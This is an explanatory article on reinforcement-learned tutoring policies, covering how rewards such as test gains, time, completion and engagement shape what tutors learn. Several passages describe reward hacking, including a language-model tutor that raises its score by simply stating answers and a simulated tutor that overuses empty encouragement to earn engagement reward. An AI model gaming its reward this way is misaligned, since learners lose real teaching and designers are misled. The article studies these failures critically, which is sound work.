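# Reinforcement-learned tutoring policies and whose interests their objectives serve

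## How a tutoring program learns what to teach next

A reinforcement-learned tutoring policy is a rule for choosing what a teaching program does next, such as which problem to set, whether to give a hint or what question to ask. A computer learns the rule from data through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that bring more of a numerical reward. Unlike games, where the method had its best-known early successes, teaching has no built-in score. People mostly want teaching to produce learning, which can't be observed directly and often takes months, so the builders of a tutor choose something they can count instead, such as test gains, minutes of use or problems completed.

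Some of these rules are sequencing policies, which choose the next problem or activity, usually from a fixed bank. Others control a conversational tutor, a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) that teaches by dialogue, and its "action" is whatever it writes next. Many programs called AI tutors use no reinforcement learning. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, coded 88 studies of language-model tutoring and found optimisation specific to tutoring in only 15. That category also includes methods other than reinforcement learning.

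### Teaching as a decision problem

The formal framework predates nearly all the software that uses it. In *Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction*, Atkinson (1972) listed four things a designer needs before deriving the best way to teach something: a model of how learning occurs, the actions the tutor may take, the objectives, and a scale for measuring the cost of the actions and the value of reaching the objectives.

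Those four supply most of a Markov decision process, the mathematical framework that reinforcement learning uses. The *state* is the current situation, which in teaching means what the student knows. An *action* is something the tutor can do. The *transition* is the probability that a given action moves the student from one state to another. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the student reached that state. States and transitions together make up the model of learning. The *reward* is the number the tutor receives, which combines the objectives and the scale. The *horizon* is how many steps count towards the reward, and one run from start to finish is an episode. The *policy*, which is what the process produces, is a rule that picks an action for each state.

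Atkinson, a psychologist at Stanford University, tried the scheme on real students learning German vocabulary. There were 84 words in seven lists of twelve. On each of 336 trials the computer displayed a list, the student tried to translate one word from it, and the computer then showed the right answer. In his model every word is unknown (U), known temporarily (T) or known permanently (P). Studying an unknown word moves it out of U with probability c; of the words that move, a share b go straight to P and the rest land in T. Studying a word already in T moves it to P with probability a. A word in T can also drop back to U when the student makes a mistake on some other word. The computer cannot see any of this, so it keeps a running probability for each state, calculated from the student's right and wrong answers, and picks the word on the displayed list with the largest value of

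a × p(T) + b × c × p(U)

which is the chance that the word becomes permanent if the student studies it now. The objective was the score on a test a week later. Atkinson assumed that only words in P would survive the week, so the policy tried to get as many words as possible into P.

He compared this policy with a random order and with letting students choose which words to study. A week later, students scored 79% under the computed policy, 58% when they had chosen for themselves and 38% under the random order. During the lesson, the ranking was reversed. Students on the random order got the most answers right because it kept testing them on words they already knew. A designer who rewarded correct answers during the lesson would therefore have chosen the random order, even though it led to the lowest scores a week later.

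Two current tutors have the same parts. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, built a sequencing policy for a Python course in ten Taipei high schools. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained a conversational mathematics tutor named EDUARDO.

| | Atkinson: German words | Chung and colleagues: Python problems | Macina and colleagues: mathematics dialogue |
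|---|---|---|---|
| State | Each word unknown, temporary or permanent | Starting performance, ceiling and learning speed in the current module | The problem, its solution, the dialogue so far, and the student's knowledge and misconceptions |
| Action | Which word to test | Which of four difficulty levels comes next | The tutor's next message |
| Transition | Fixed probabilities from earlier experiments | A formula calibrated on a pilot study | The reply of another language model |
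| Reward | Permanent words at the end, standing for the score a week later | Predicted performance | Gain from a pre-test to a post-test, subject to two conditions on the tutor's conduct |
| Horizon | One session of 336 trials | A limited number of problems ahead | One problem, at most 22 turns |
| Students | Real | Real | Simulated during training |

The systems differ in the transition row. Atkinson and Chung's team wrote formulas for how they thought a student changes. EDUARDO instead uses a frozen language model to play the student, and the model's reply is the next step.

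### Estimating what a student knows

In all these systems, the tutor cannot directly observe the information it most needs, which is how well the student understands the material. A student may guess the right answer by luck, or understand the material and mistype the answer. Mathematicians call this kind of decision problem a partially observable Markov decision process, and the tutor has to act on an estimate of the student's state.

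Bayesian knowledge tracing is a widely used way to make this estimate. In *Modeling Student Knowledge*, Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000) explain how it worked in the Cognitive Tutors, a family of programming and mathematics tutors whose mathematics versions were then in about 150 American schools. They call it a variation on Atkinson's scheme. The model treats each skill as being in one of two hidden states, learned or unlearned, and uses four probabilities: that the student knew the skill beforehand (the prior), that they make a mistake despite knowing it (slip), that they answer correctly without knowing it (guess), and that they learn it at each attempt (the learning rate).

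Take a prior of 0.40, a slip of 0.10, a guess of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.15, and suppose the student answers correctly. There are two ways that could have happened. The student knew the skill and did not slip, with probability 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, or did not know it and guessed, with probability 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The share belonging to real knowledge is

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

The attempt was also a chance to learn, so 15% of the remaining doubt moves across:

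0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.7875, or about 0.79

The same two steps would have lowered the estimate from 0.40 to about 0.22 if the answer had been wrong. A second correct answer after the first raises it from 0.79 to just over 0.95.

That last figure matters because the Cognitive Tutors counted a skill as mastered when its estimate reached 0.95. According to Corbett and colleagues, a student kept getting problems in a section until the estimate for every skill in it had reached that level. The four numbers came from earlier students' records, but people set the threshold and the rule for continuing practice by hand. Knowledge tracing estimates the state but is not itself a policy, and the Cognitive Tutors did not use reinforcement learning to get one.

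*Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (van de Sande, 2013) derives where the model's estimate settles after a long run of answers. With the numbers above, the estimate for a student who gets every question wrong settles at about 0.17, not zero, because the model assumes a 15% chance of learning at every attempt, even a failed one. If the guess and slip probabilities add up to more than one, a correct answer lowers the estimate. The version in the Cognitive Tutors also left out forgetting, which is a large omission for anyone who cares what students can still do at the end of the school year.

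Chung and colleagues dropped the two-state version for a more practical reason. Their students were writing code, and beginners seldom get code right the first time, often because of a slip such as a missing bracket rather than a misunderstanding. Knowledge tracing based on those first attempts would have indicated that no one was learning. So they tracked mastery on a continuous scale and used a language model to assess the evidence, including how many serious attempts a problem took and whether the student asked the chatbot for explanations or just for the answer. Conversational tutors have a similar difficulty. As Adak and colleagues point out, classical knowledge tracing expects a series of marked answers, but in a dialogue the evidence is in free-form sentences. Researchers now use language models to identify which skills a student's turn involves and whether the student got them right.

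### Where the learning happens

The word "adaptive" has two meanings in educational software, and sellers rarely say which one they intend. Atkinson (1974), in *Adaptive instructional systems*, used it for both: the program varies the sequence of instruction according to each student's record, and it also modifies itself as more students finish the course and their records reveal its defects. The Cognitive Tutors adapted only in the first sense, because they chose each student's path by a fixed rule. Reinforcement learning is a way of changing such a rule.

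A policy can learn from old records or while it teaches. Chung's team relied mainly on records, running a pilot in the summer of 2024 and using it to calibrate their model of the student before the main course began in 2025. This approach avoids giving students bad lessons just to collect data, but the records cover only what earlier tutors happened to do. Learning while teaching removes that limit, but the program has to try actions whose value it does not yet know on real students, who may get worse lessons as a result. Singla, Rafferty and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Education*, note that reinforcement learning typically needs millions of training episodes, far more than any school could supply. That is a large part of the appeal of simulated students, programs that stand in for learners during training. EDUARDO learned by trial and error with simulated students instead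 of children.

Designers also choose how far ahead the policy looks. The simplest learner is a bandit, named after the one-armed bandits in casinos. It repeatedly picks one of several options, receives a reward, and over time picks the better options more often. Singla and colleagues describe bandits that assign each student to one version of a lesson and steer later students towards whichever version has worked best so far. A contextual bandit also takes account of facts about the individual student. Both kinds ignore how today's action affects which actions will be useful tomorrow. Full reinforcement learning is designed to take that effect into account.

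Many teaching actions show their benefit only later. Suppes and Zanotti (1996), in *Mastery learning of elementary mathematics*, found that for a pupil who is badly stuck, reviewing the prerequisites of a skill works better than drilling the skill. Among 211 pupils failing at one late third-grade addition skill, the error rate on two successive tries was 68% and 91% before the review and 34% and 33% after it. The program picked these pupils because they were failing, and the figures include no comparison group, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway. A policy trained to maximize total reward over twenty problems could learn to assign this review, but a bandit algorithm rewarded only for success on the next problem would be unlikely to if the prerequisite problems were harder for the pupil than some easy exercise elsewhere.

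Looking further ahead takes more computation and relies more on the model of the student. Atkinson wanted a policy that considered every possible sequence of remaining trials, but he found the calculations too long "even for a large computer", so his policy looked only one trial ahead. This made it short-sighted, but it was not strictly a bandit because it used a model of how words change state. Chung's policy generates many possible sequences of upcoming problems, simulates how the student would do on each, and assigns the first problem from the best sequence. It repeats the process after each problem.

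### From teaching machines to language models

In 1960, Ronald Howard, one of the founders of the theory of decision processes, published a book on the subject and a two-page paper suggesting that computers could fit the order of instruction to each student. His doctoral student Richard Smallwood took up the idea in a 1962 dissertation, *A Decision Structure for Teaching Machines*, which was probably the first test of such a policy on real students. Smallwood's own student Edward Sondik later worked out how to plan with hidden states in general, and credited the teaching problem with prompting that work. Atkinson, Patrick Suppes and others at Stanford continued to work on teaching policies into the 1970s. Efforts to derive optimal policies then nearly stopped for a quarter of a century, even as tutors with hand-set rules spread through schools.

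The idea came back in the early 2000s, when reinforcement learning was already its own field, and picked up again in the 2010s with large online courses and deep neural networks. By the end of 2018 there were 41 controlled studies with human learners, and the learned policy did better in over half of them. Nearly all of that work was about sequencing. Language models then made it possible to train what the tutor says. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used simulated dialogues, with no human-labelled examples, to train a fairly small model of seven billion parameters to perform similarly to larger commercial tutors. EDUARDO, from an overlapping group, builds on that work. The Taipei system combines the older approach with a chatbot. Reinforcement learning only chooses the problems, while the chatbot follows written instructions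 to hold back answers until a student has made a real effort.

### The number that stands in for learning

Every reward in the table above is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the actual goal. Even Atkinson's delayed test was a proxy, since people learn German to do more than translate 84 words the following week. Proxies are unavoidable and often harmless, but they cause problems when a program searches hard for ways to raise them.

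The 0.95 threshold shows how little it takes. Imagine a policy that earns a point each time a skill's estimate passes 0.95, with the four numbers from the worked example. Imagine too that the problem bank mixes written answers with true-or-false questions, while the tutor uses a single guess rate of 0.20 for the skill. Two correct answers in a row earn the point. A student who knows nothing has a 4% chance of guessing two written answers at that rate and a 25% chance of guessing two true-or-false ones. A policy that favours true-or-false questions will therefore collect points faster, and its students will know no more than before. The case is invented, but the ingredients are ordinary. The estimate was a reasonable guide for deciding when to move on, and it became a target the moment someone attached a reward to it. Some conversational tutors already train on something close to this. *StudentSim*,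 a 2026 paper on simulated learners, describes a method in which a knowledge-tracing model predicts whether the student will answer correctly after each candidate reply, and the tutor learns to prefer the replies with better predictions. (That method trains on comparisons between replies, a relative of reinforcement learning.)

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour that defeats the reward's purpose, and it requires no intent. Macina and colleagues give an example from the reward that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used. After the dialogue, the simulated student tried the same problem again and could still see the tutor's words. The easiest way for the tutor to raise the score was therefore to state the answer, which the student could copy. The reward's designers had foreseen this and added a penalty for it, so the tutor's behaviour depended on how they balanced the penalty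 against the score.

Adak and colleagues describe a tradeoff between frequent and delayed rewards. Frequent rewards, given for each reply or answer, are "learnable but gameable". Delayed rewards, such as those based on an exam months later, are closer to the real learning people want, but they are noisy, and there are so many actions between the first lesson and the exam that it is hard to tell which of them helped.

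Someone has to choose the program's objective, and that choice determines how teaching time is divided among pupils. Atkinson considered a school with a fixed amount of computer time to divide among a first-grade class learning to read. Each child's predicted test score rises with time t along a curve, α − β × e^(−γt), which flattens out at that child's own ceiling. He fitted the curve to real pupils, then calculated the best division of time under several objectives, keeping the class and software the same. Maximising the class average raised it 15% above what an equal split would give, but also raised the variance, a measure of the spread between children, by roughly 15%, because the quick learners pulled ahead. Minimising the variance cut it by 12% and lowered the average. Maximising the average on condition that the computer did not widen the spread raised the average by 8% and cut the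 variance by 6%. These figures were predictions, and no school had tried the policies.

Atkinson understandably preferred the last of these, but the mathematics does not determine that choice. After nearly twenty years of building computer-based courses, Suppes and Zanotti wrote that bargaining, negotiation and "relative positions of power" settle what a curriculum emphasises, and that their own methods for optimising a student's learning apply only once those decisions are made. School authorities, companies or researchers may take part in that bargaining. The student's behaviour earns the reward, but the student has seldom chosen it, which raises the question of whose interests the reward serves in any tutoring policy.

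Atkinson was "alarmed" by the number of people who thought learners were the best judges of what and how to study. Part of his evidence against this view was a vocabulary experiment in which students who chose their own words scored 58%, against 79% for those whose words the computer chose. This is decent evidence about who should pick the next word, but the experimenter had chosen the delayed test that every student was working towards.

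## Rewarding speed and completion

Atkinson had to wait a week for the score he cared about. Time and completion are much easier to collect, because a computer can record how long a student took as soon as the answer arrives and reward the policy after every problem. Designers have rewarded policies for reducing the time a student spends on a problem, reducing the number of teaching steps before a student counts as having mastered the material, and increasing the number of problems or game levels a student finishes.

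Students who have learned something usually work faster, so these measures are reasonable proxies for learning. But the policy also chooses the work, so it can raise its reward without students learning more. It can set easier problems, show solutions instead of asking for them, give more away in hints, or skip review that would help only after measurement ends.

### Seconds per problem

Beck, Woolf and Beal (2000), in *ADVISOR*, described a program that learned from data how to run AnimalWatch, an arithmetic tutor for schoolchildren. They hoped to make tutors cheaper to build by automating teaching decisions. A companion paper, Beck and Woolf's *Reasoning from data rather than theory* (2000), explains the program's two parts. The first was a simulated student, which the team built by fitting equations to about 11,000 recorded responses from real students. The equations used 48 facts about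 the student, the topic, the problem and the hints so far to predict how long the next response would take and whether it would be correct. The second part used reinforcement learning, trying teaching actions on the simulated student until the student solved the problem, then receiving a reward inversely proportional to the time taken.

The team then tested the trained policy on 120 real sixth-graders, aged about 11. Those using the ordinary AnimalWatch averaged 39.7 seconds per problem, and those using ADVISOR averaged 27.7, or 30% less. Beck and Woolf report no error counts for the two groups and no test of what they had learned.

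The average time per problem can fall without any child becoming faster. Suppose a tutor has short problems that take 20 seconds and long ones that take 60. If it sets equal numbers of each, the average is 40 seconds. If it sets four short problems for every long one, the average drops to 28, nearly the same fall as in the AnimalWatch trial. ADVISOR may well have done better than this, since a good hint at the right moment also saves time, but the average alone can't distinguish quicker solving from a larger share of short problems.

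Mistakes counted against the policy only through the time they added. The simulated student also predicted them poorly. Its predicted times had a correlation of 0.62 with the real ones (1 would be a perfect match), but the correlation for correctness was only 0.24. Its correctness predictions were about right on average but often wrong in individual cases.

The method could also be used for goals unrelated to time. Beck and Woolf give the example of having students make exactly one mistake per problem, and the same procedure would have searched for a policy to achieve that. They saw this flexibility as an advantage because schools keep changing what they consider useful to learn.

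Even when help really does get a student through the current problem faster, it may not help with the next one. Schmucker (2025) trained policies to choose what help a student gets before retrying a question, such as a hint or a definition of a key word, and compared them with randomly chosen help in over 166,000 live sessions. The trained policy improved learning outcomes, but the kinds of help that most improved the second attempt were not always the best for later questions.

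### Levels finished in a game

In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) worked on Refraction, a puzzle game in which players split laser beams to send the right fraction of power to each spaceship. More than 500,000 people had played it, but many online players quit early. The team wanted to keep them playing by choosing the order of seven early concepts, each with two to four levels. The policy chose six of the concepts, one at a time, and a harder test level followed.

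The reward was one point for each concept completed after the first, and the point for the last concept also required passing the test level. Mandel and colleagues learned the policy from the records of about 11,300 players who had received the concepts in random order. They then tested it on 2,000 real players, split into four equal groups. Players under the learned policy earned 32% more reward than players who got a random order or the game designers' handmade order. The gain was 0.38 of a concept, or about one level. The designers' order did no better than random, which is a reasonable argument for learning the order from data.

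Nobody measured whether these players knew more about fractions afterwards. Mandel and colleagues call measuring total learning "impractical" in a game that players can leave at any time. They argue that a child has to be engaged to learn anything, and that finishing a set of levels takes some mastery of its concept. Both points are fair, but the researchers also say that players can eventually get through most levels by trial and error. This is partly why completing the first concept earns no reward, since a player who finishes one concept and quits seems less likely to have learned from it than one who carries on.

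It is hard to judge from this reward whether the policy helped weaker players. As far as the team could tell, it sent players who did well in the introduction on to halves, which involve mathematics, and gave players who did badly spatial puzzles, which don't. That could be good teaching if children who get comfortable with the laser beams then stay long enough to reach the fractions. But weaker players may instead have collected a point or two for material with no fractions and then left. Many players probably left early, because a 32% gain worth 0.38 implies an average of only about 1.6 rewarded concepts out of a possible five. Since players earn points only while they stay, the reward also comes close to rewarding longer use.

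### Learning gain against time

Shen's 2019 dissertation, *Improving Learning & Reducing Time*, tried both rewards in the same tutor, Deep Thought, which teaches logic proofs to undergraduates at North Carolina State University. Shen used reinforcement learning on the records of 570 earlier students to produce two policies. Each policy decided only whether the student would solve the next problem or study a worked example, in which the tutor shows an expert's solution step by step. The reward for one policy was the change in a student's score from one level of the course to the next. The reward for the other was the negative logarithm of the time taken, so halving the time raised the reward by the same amount whether it fell from four hours to two or from two to one.

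Two classroom experiments with real students followed, in autumn 2017 and spring 2018. Shen split the students at the median pre-test score. With the two terms pooled, neither policy made a significant difference to the stronger half. The weaker half did respond:

| Weaker half of students | Learning-gain reward | Time reward | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 18 | 18 | 55 |
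| Post-test score (out of 100) | 52.2 | 45.3 | 39.8 |
| Hours in the tutor | 3.27 | 3.00 | 3.96 |
| Practice problems solved | 6.4 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Worked examples studied | 5.7 | 7.9 | 6.4 |

Compared with random choice, the time policy saved these students almost an hour and the learning policy raised their scores by 12 points. The seven-point difference between the two policies was not statistically significant. The policies were also never properly tested against each other, because an administrative error left only 12 students on the learning policy in the second term.

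In the second term, the weaker students scored 45.3 under the time policy and 45.8 under random choice, and Shen concluded that the hour saved by the policy seemingly did no harm to learning. But the two groups had only 18 and 15 students, and their scores varied so widely that the result is compatible with a true loss or gain of about 11 points.

The last two rows of the table suggest that the policy saved time by assigning more examples, often two in a row, and fewer problems, because reading a proof is quicker than finding one. This reward favors a policy that shows only examples. The course's instructors prevented that with a rule outside the reward, which required at least one example and one problem in every level, plus a final problem that the student solved without help.

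The time policy did not save time for the class as a whole. Its students averaged 3.08 hours in spring 2018, compared with 2.90 under random choice. The stronger students took 3.12 hours and scored 50 under the time policy, compared with 2.34 hours and a score of 58 under random choice, although both differences could be due to chance. In the first term, students under the learning policy had finished in 2.7 hours on average, compared with 3.6 under random choice, even though that policy's reward did not depend on time.

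In the old records, students who finished faster tended to score higher, which made the time reward seem sensible. But the correlation was only 0.19, so time accounted for less than 4% of the variation in scores. The faster students may have already understood logic, in which case hurrying the others would not help them understand it.

### Steps to mastery

*PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026) reduced the problem to a small simulation for engineering education, with no real students. At each step, a program chose to teach, quiz or review, and the simulated student's mastery of each concept ranged from level 0 to level 3. An episode ended when every concept had reached level 3, or after 100 steps. The program lost 1 point for each step and 0.20 for each wrong quiz answer, and gained 1 point for each correct answer and 500 for full mastery.

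The program learned with SARSA, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from the reward that follows and the action taken next. Hallmark trained one version that tracked only a summary of the student's overall mastery and another that tracked every concept separately. Hallmark trained each version for 2,000 episodes and repeated the training ten times from different random starting points.

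| | Fixed teach–quiz–review order | Learned policy, overall mastery | Learned policy, each concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to mastery | 37.33 | 25.25 | 26.14 |
| Quiz | 33.3% | 36.1% | 38.6% |
| Teach | 33.3% | 33.2% | 31.9% |
| Review | 33.3% | 30.7% | 29.5% |

The reward explains why the shift was towards quizzes. A correct quiz answer earns back the points lost for taking that step. Teaching raises mastery but loses a full point. Review also loses a point and has no special benefit, because the simulated student never forgets. A concept at level 3 stays there whether or not the program returns to it. Real teachers review because knowledge fades. Atkinson's model included forgetting, so his policy had a reason to return to old words.

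The 500-point bonus adds pressure to finish quickly. The program discounted future rewards by 10% per step, a common way of making earlier rewards count for more. Seen from the first step, the bonus is worth about 40 points if it arrives on step 25, about 36 on step 26, and only about 11 on step 37. Finishing on step 25 instead of step 26 is therefore worth about four points, more than a correct quiz answer.

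Hallmark calls the learned policy "quiz-dominant", which is a strong term for a shift of three to five percentage points. Lessons also got shorter, so the simulated student had fewer quizzes and reviews than under the fixed order. Multiplying the shares by the number of steps gives 9 or 10 quizzes per episode, down from about 12, while reviews fell from about 12 to fewer than 8. The loss of review is more worrying than the emphasis on quizzes, because quizzes make students recall material, which helps them remember it.

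Some of the figures are odd. A baseline that chose actions at random took exactly 37.33 steps in each of the ten runs, the same as the fixed order, and it's hard to see how random choices could be so regular. The learned policies' average total reward was 123 to 126 points, far below the 470 or more that a 25-step episode ending in mastery should earn under the stated rules. Hallmark has not yet run a version with forgetting, so the explanation rests only on reasoning about the reward.

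The proposed redesign would record how long ago the student last recalled each concept, let mastery decay with some probability, and add a bonus for lasting mastery or a penalty for lost mastery. Review could then increase the program's total reward.

### When a saved minute is a real gain

Speed is still a reasonable goal. An hour of practice that teaches nothing takes time from other subjects or sleep. A tutor rewarded only for the final score could keep students working for hours to gain another half point.

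Some tutoring time seems to be wasted. *Exploring Induced Pedagogical Strategies Through a Markov Decision Process Framework* (Shen, 2018) describes a 2014 experiment by McLaren and colleagues with high-school chemistry students. Those who studied worked examples took 30% as long as those who solved problems with a tutor's help, with no significant difference in learning gains. The researchers assigned the formats without using reinforcement learning. Shen also reviews an experiment that found examples more effective for inexperienced learners and problem solving for experienced ones. Replacing problems with examples to save time may therefore have been right for the weaker logic students.

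RLATES, a database design tutor that did use reinforcement learning with time as its reward, had a similar result. It trained on simulated students first. According to Shen, real students using it spent significantly less time than students using a version without reinforcement learning, and the two groups' exam results did not differ significantly.

A policy rewarded for reducing time per problem can do so by choosing easier problems. Rewarding it for reducing the time learners take to reach a fixed standard avoids this, provided the policy can't influence the test of that standard. Shen describes two policies closer to this second kind, one by Rafferty and colleagues and one by Whitehill and Movellan, which aimed to minimise the expected time for people to grasp a concept or learn foreign vocabulary. Rafferty's team beat a random policy in a trial with real learners, and Whitehill and Movellan's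 policy compared well with two hand-made ones. A tutor's own estimate of mastery is a weaker standard because the policy can influence it through the questions it chooses, as with the true-or-false questions and the 0.95 threshold.

A designer can also combine the two goals by rewarding learning and subtracting a penalty for each minute, but someone has to decide how large the penalty should be. If the averages for the weaker logic students are taken at face value, students under the learning policy spent 16 more minutes than those under the time policy and gained seven more points. The time policy is therefore the better choice only for someone who thinks a minute is worth more than about 0.4 of a test point. A student with three other courses might think so, while a lecturer worried about the exam might not. A company whose income depends on use may prefer that students spend more time.

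## Rewarding engagement

A reward for engagement usually pushes a tutoring policy to keep students at the screen, unlike a reward for speed, which pushes it to finish with them quickly. The argument for rewarding engagement is that students who stop using a tutor stop learning from it, and that software can record use without testing them. But people use "engagement" to mean several quite different things.

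Minutes of use are the obvious measure of engagement. App companies also track return visits, and researchers who study conversational tutors often count the messages students send. Students report their own interest, usually on a questionnaire. For instance, in *The effects of frequency, duration, and intensity on L2 learning through Duolingo*, Sudina and Plonsky gave 287 learners of Spanish or French motivation scales along with their language tests. Mental effort is the hardest to record and probably the most closely related to learning, since a student can sit in front of an explanation for ten minutes without thinking about it.

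A tutor can do well on one measure of engagement and badly on another. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports on Goblins, a mathematics tutor that an Arizona district offered to 6,000 middle schoolers. Half of them solved at least two problems a week, which is a high share for educational software. Only 6% used it for half an hour a week, a more commonly recommended amount. The students who solved two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who did less, but they may have been keener on mathematics to begin with.

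### A simulated tutor that learned to encourage

In *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) tested directly, but only in simulation, how an engagement reward affects a tutoring policy. Their tutor taught 27 Python programming concepts to struggling, average and advanced simulated students. The tutor, a contextual bandit, chose one of eight actions at each step. Olukola and Rahimi scored each action by how much thinking it requires of a student, from 0 for encouragement to 1 for a challenge.

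The study compared four designs. The first rewarded only engagement, and the second rewarded only mastery. The third used a mixed reward that weighted engagement at 30%, mastery at 50%, and the suitability of the action at 20%. The fourth used the same mixed reward but constrained what the tutor could do. Each design ran for 4,500 interactions, split into 30 sessions of 150.

| Action (mental demand) | Engagement only | Mastery only | Mixed | Mixed with constraints |
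|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage (0) | 25.8% | 1.9% | 32.6% | 12.2% |
| Explain simply (0.2) | 16.6% | 27.3% | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Give a hint (0.3) | 26.8% | 7.5% | 6.2% | 14.2% |
| Explain in detail (0.4) | 3.3% | 40.2% | 5.7% | 13.5% |
| Check knowledge (0.5) | 2.6% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 10.9% |
| Give an example (0.5) | 20.6% | 11.0% | 30.0% | 18.4% |
| Set an exercise (0.8) | 3.1% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 10.0% |
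| Set a challenge (1) | 1.3% | 5.7% | 2.8% | 8.6% |

In this simulation, encouragement raised engagement more than any other action but taught students nothing. The tutor with the engagement reward used encouragement for about a quarter of its actions and hardly ever set an exercise or a challenge. The tutor with the mixed reward encouraged students even more often, although mastery had the largest weight in its reward.

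The weights alone are misleading, because they apply to numbers of very different sizes. Before weighting, Olukola and Rahimi multiplied changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100. Encouragement could raise engagement by 0.8, and a teaching step typically raised mastery by about 0.01. Their contributions to the mixed reward were therefore

encouragement: 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72

a teaching step: 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.50

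A word of encouragement could earn more from engagement than a typical teaching step earned from mastery, despite engagement's smaller weight. If the engagement multiplier had been 1 instead of 3, encouragement would have earned only 0.24. Olukola and Rahimi arrive at this lower figure because they leave out the factor of three when they explain the result. With the actual multipliers, the designers would have had to cut the engagement weight to about 0.21 to make the two equal. This comparison is rough, since teaching also changes engagement and many steps raised mastery by less than 0.01. Even so, it shows that "50% mastery" in a description of a tutor is hard to interpret without knowing the units of the other half.

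The scale factors help explain why the mixed tutor often chose encouragement, but not why it did so more than the tutor rewarded only for engagement. If encouragement always gives the biggest boost, the engagement-only tutor should have chosen it nearly every time. Individual runs may have got stuck on whatever action earned high rewards early on. When Olukola and Rahimi removed one of the constraints from the fourth design but kept the mixed reward, one session had 133 encouragements out of 150 actions and another had 137 simple explanations. The gap between 25.8% and 32.6% is 306 actions, or about two sessions' worth out of 30, so a few stuck sessions could have produced it. Both figures are high for an action that teaches nothing, but I would not make much of which is higher.

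### Four constraints and a severity index

The constraints are an attempt to define a safe tutor without trusting its reward:

- **Prerequisites.** The tutor may teach a concept only when the student has reached a minimum mastery of everything it builds on.
- **Progress.** Over any ten interactions, mastery of the concepts that are open to the student but unfinished must rise by at least 0.0023 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.
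- **Mental demand.** Over any ten interactions, the tutor's actions must average at least 0.4 on the demand scale.
- **Balance.** Total engagement reward may not exceed 1.2 times total mastery reward, after rescaling both to a common range.

While the tutor was learning, the software enforced only the prerequisite and demand rules. Olukola and Rahimi checked progress and balance afterwards from the session logs.

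The Reward Hacking Severity Index combines reward and rule-breaking. It multiplies a tutor's total reward, as a fraction of the highest total under any design, by a violation score. This score is the square root of the average squared violation rate for progress, demand and balance. The mixed tutor's rates were 0.517, 0.580 and 0.704, which give a score of about 0.61. Its total reward was 52% of the highest, so its index was about 0.317 (0.52 × 0.61). A tutor can get a low index by earning little reward or by breaking few rules.

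| | Engagement only | Mixed | Mastery only | Mixed with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 148.8 | 78.0 | 47.5 | 64.4 |
| Progress rule broken | 53.8% | 51.7% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| Demand rule broken | 70.8% | 58.0% | 39.1% | 5.8% |
| Balance rule broken | 67.7% | 70.4% | 32.9% | 34.5% |
| Severity index | 0.645 | 0.317 | 0.105 | 0.102 |
| Mastery gain, struggling students | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
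| Mastery gain, average students | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Mastery gain, advanced students | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.022 |

The index has the same problem with units as the mixed reward. Each tutor's total seems to be based on its own reward, since the mastery-only total of 47.5 is almost exactly that tutor's average gain times 27 concepts times the multiplier of 100. The index divides this total by one made of engagement points. Raising the multiplier to 200 would double the mastery-only tutor's index to about 0.21, even if the tutor taught the same lessons. The violation rates are easier to interpret.

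By those rates, the constrained tutor clearly outperforms the mastery-only tutor only on mental demand, where the software forced it to comply. The two are close on progress and balance. Their indices did not differ significantly (p = 0.072), and the mastery-only tutor scored slightly higher when Olukola and Rahimi rescored the logs with a demand floor of 0.45 or higher. In this simulation, removing engagement from the reward worked about as well as keeping it and adding constraints.

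It is less clear whether the constraints improved learning. Learning gains were about a quarter lower under the mixed reward than under the constrained version, but the difference was not statistically significant for any kind of student (p > 0.14). With ten runs for each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. All the gains were small. An average rise of 0.018 across 27 concepts adds up to about half of one concept after 150 interactions.

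Removing the demand floor raised the index to 0.264, and removing the prerequisite rule raised it to 0.240. Olukola and Rahimi consider the demand floor the most important safeguard, mainly because tutors without it got stuck on single actions, but those two indices did not differ significantly either. Oddly, the tutor without the prerequisite rule broke the demand floor in 60% of the ten-interaction windows, even though the floor was supposedly still on.

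A more serious objection is that the designers created the problem themselves by giving the tutor an action with the largest engagement boost and no educational value. The tutor used it. They call this a "worst-case abstraction" and accept that well-timed encouragement can keep a struggling student going. But their simulated students stayed for all 150 interactions whatever the tutor did, so encouragement could not help by keeping them going. The experiment is good evidence that a learning program will exploit a useless action if it earns a high reward. Finding out how often real tutors have such an action would require studies with real students.

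### Choosing a teaching style for Dutch pupils

In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation and then tried it on Dutch high-school pupils using a chatbot from the tutoring company Futurewhiz. The policy picked one of 20 sets of written instructions based on the subject and topic, and the chatbot followed that set for the whole conversation. Because the policy made only one choice per conversation, this was again a contextual bandit.

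Pupils often leave after a chat without doing any exercises, so the team needed a reward that did not depend on exercise scores. They had another language model answer 14 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, and weighted each answer according to how well it correlated with human experts' ratings across 138 conversations. Explaining or correcting one's own mistakes had the largest weight, 0.436. Sending at least four substantive messages had a weight of 0.315, more than twice the 0.150 for showing understanding. Curiosity had a weight of −0.161, so the reward fell when a pupil asked a question that went beyond what the lesson required.

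The lower ratings that curious pupils got in those 138 conversations may have an innocent explanation. But a correlation in old records is a poor reason to train a tutor towards conversations with less curiosity, just as the weak link between speed and scores was a poor reason to hurry Shen's logic students.

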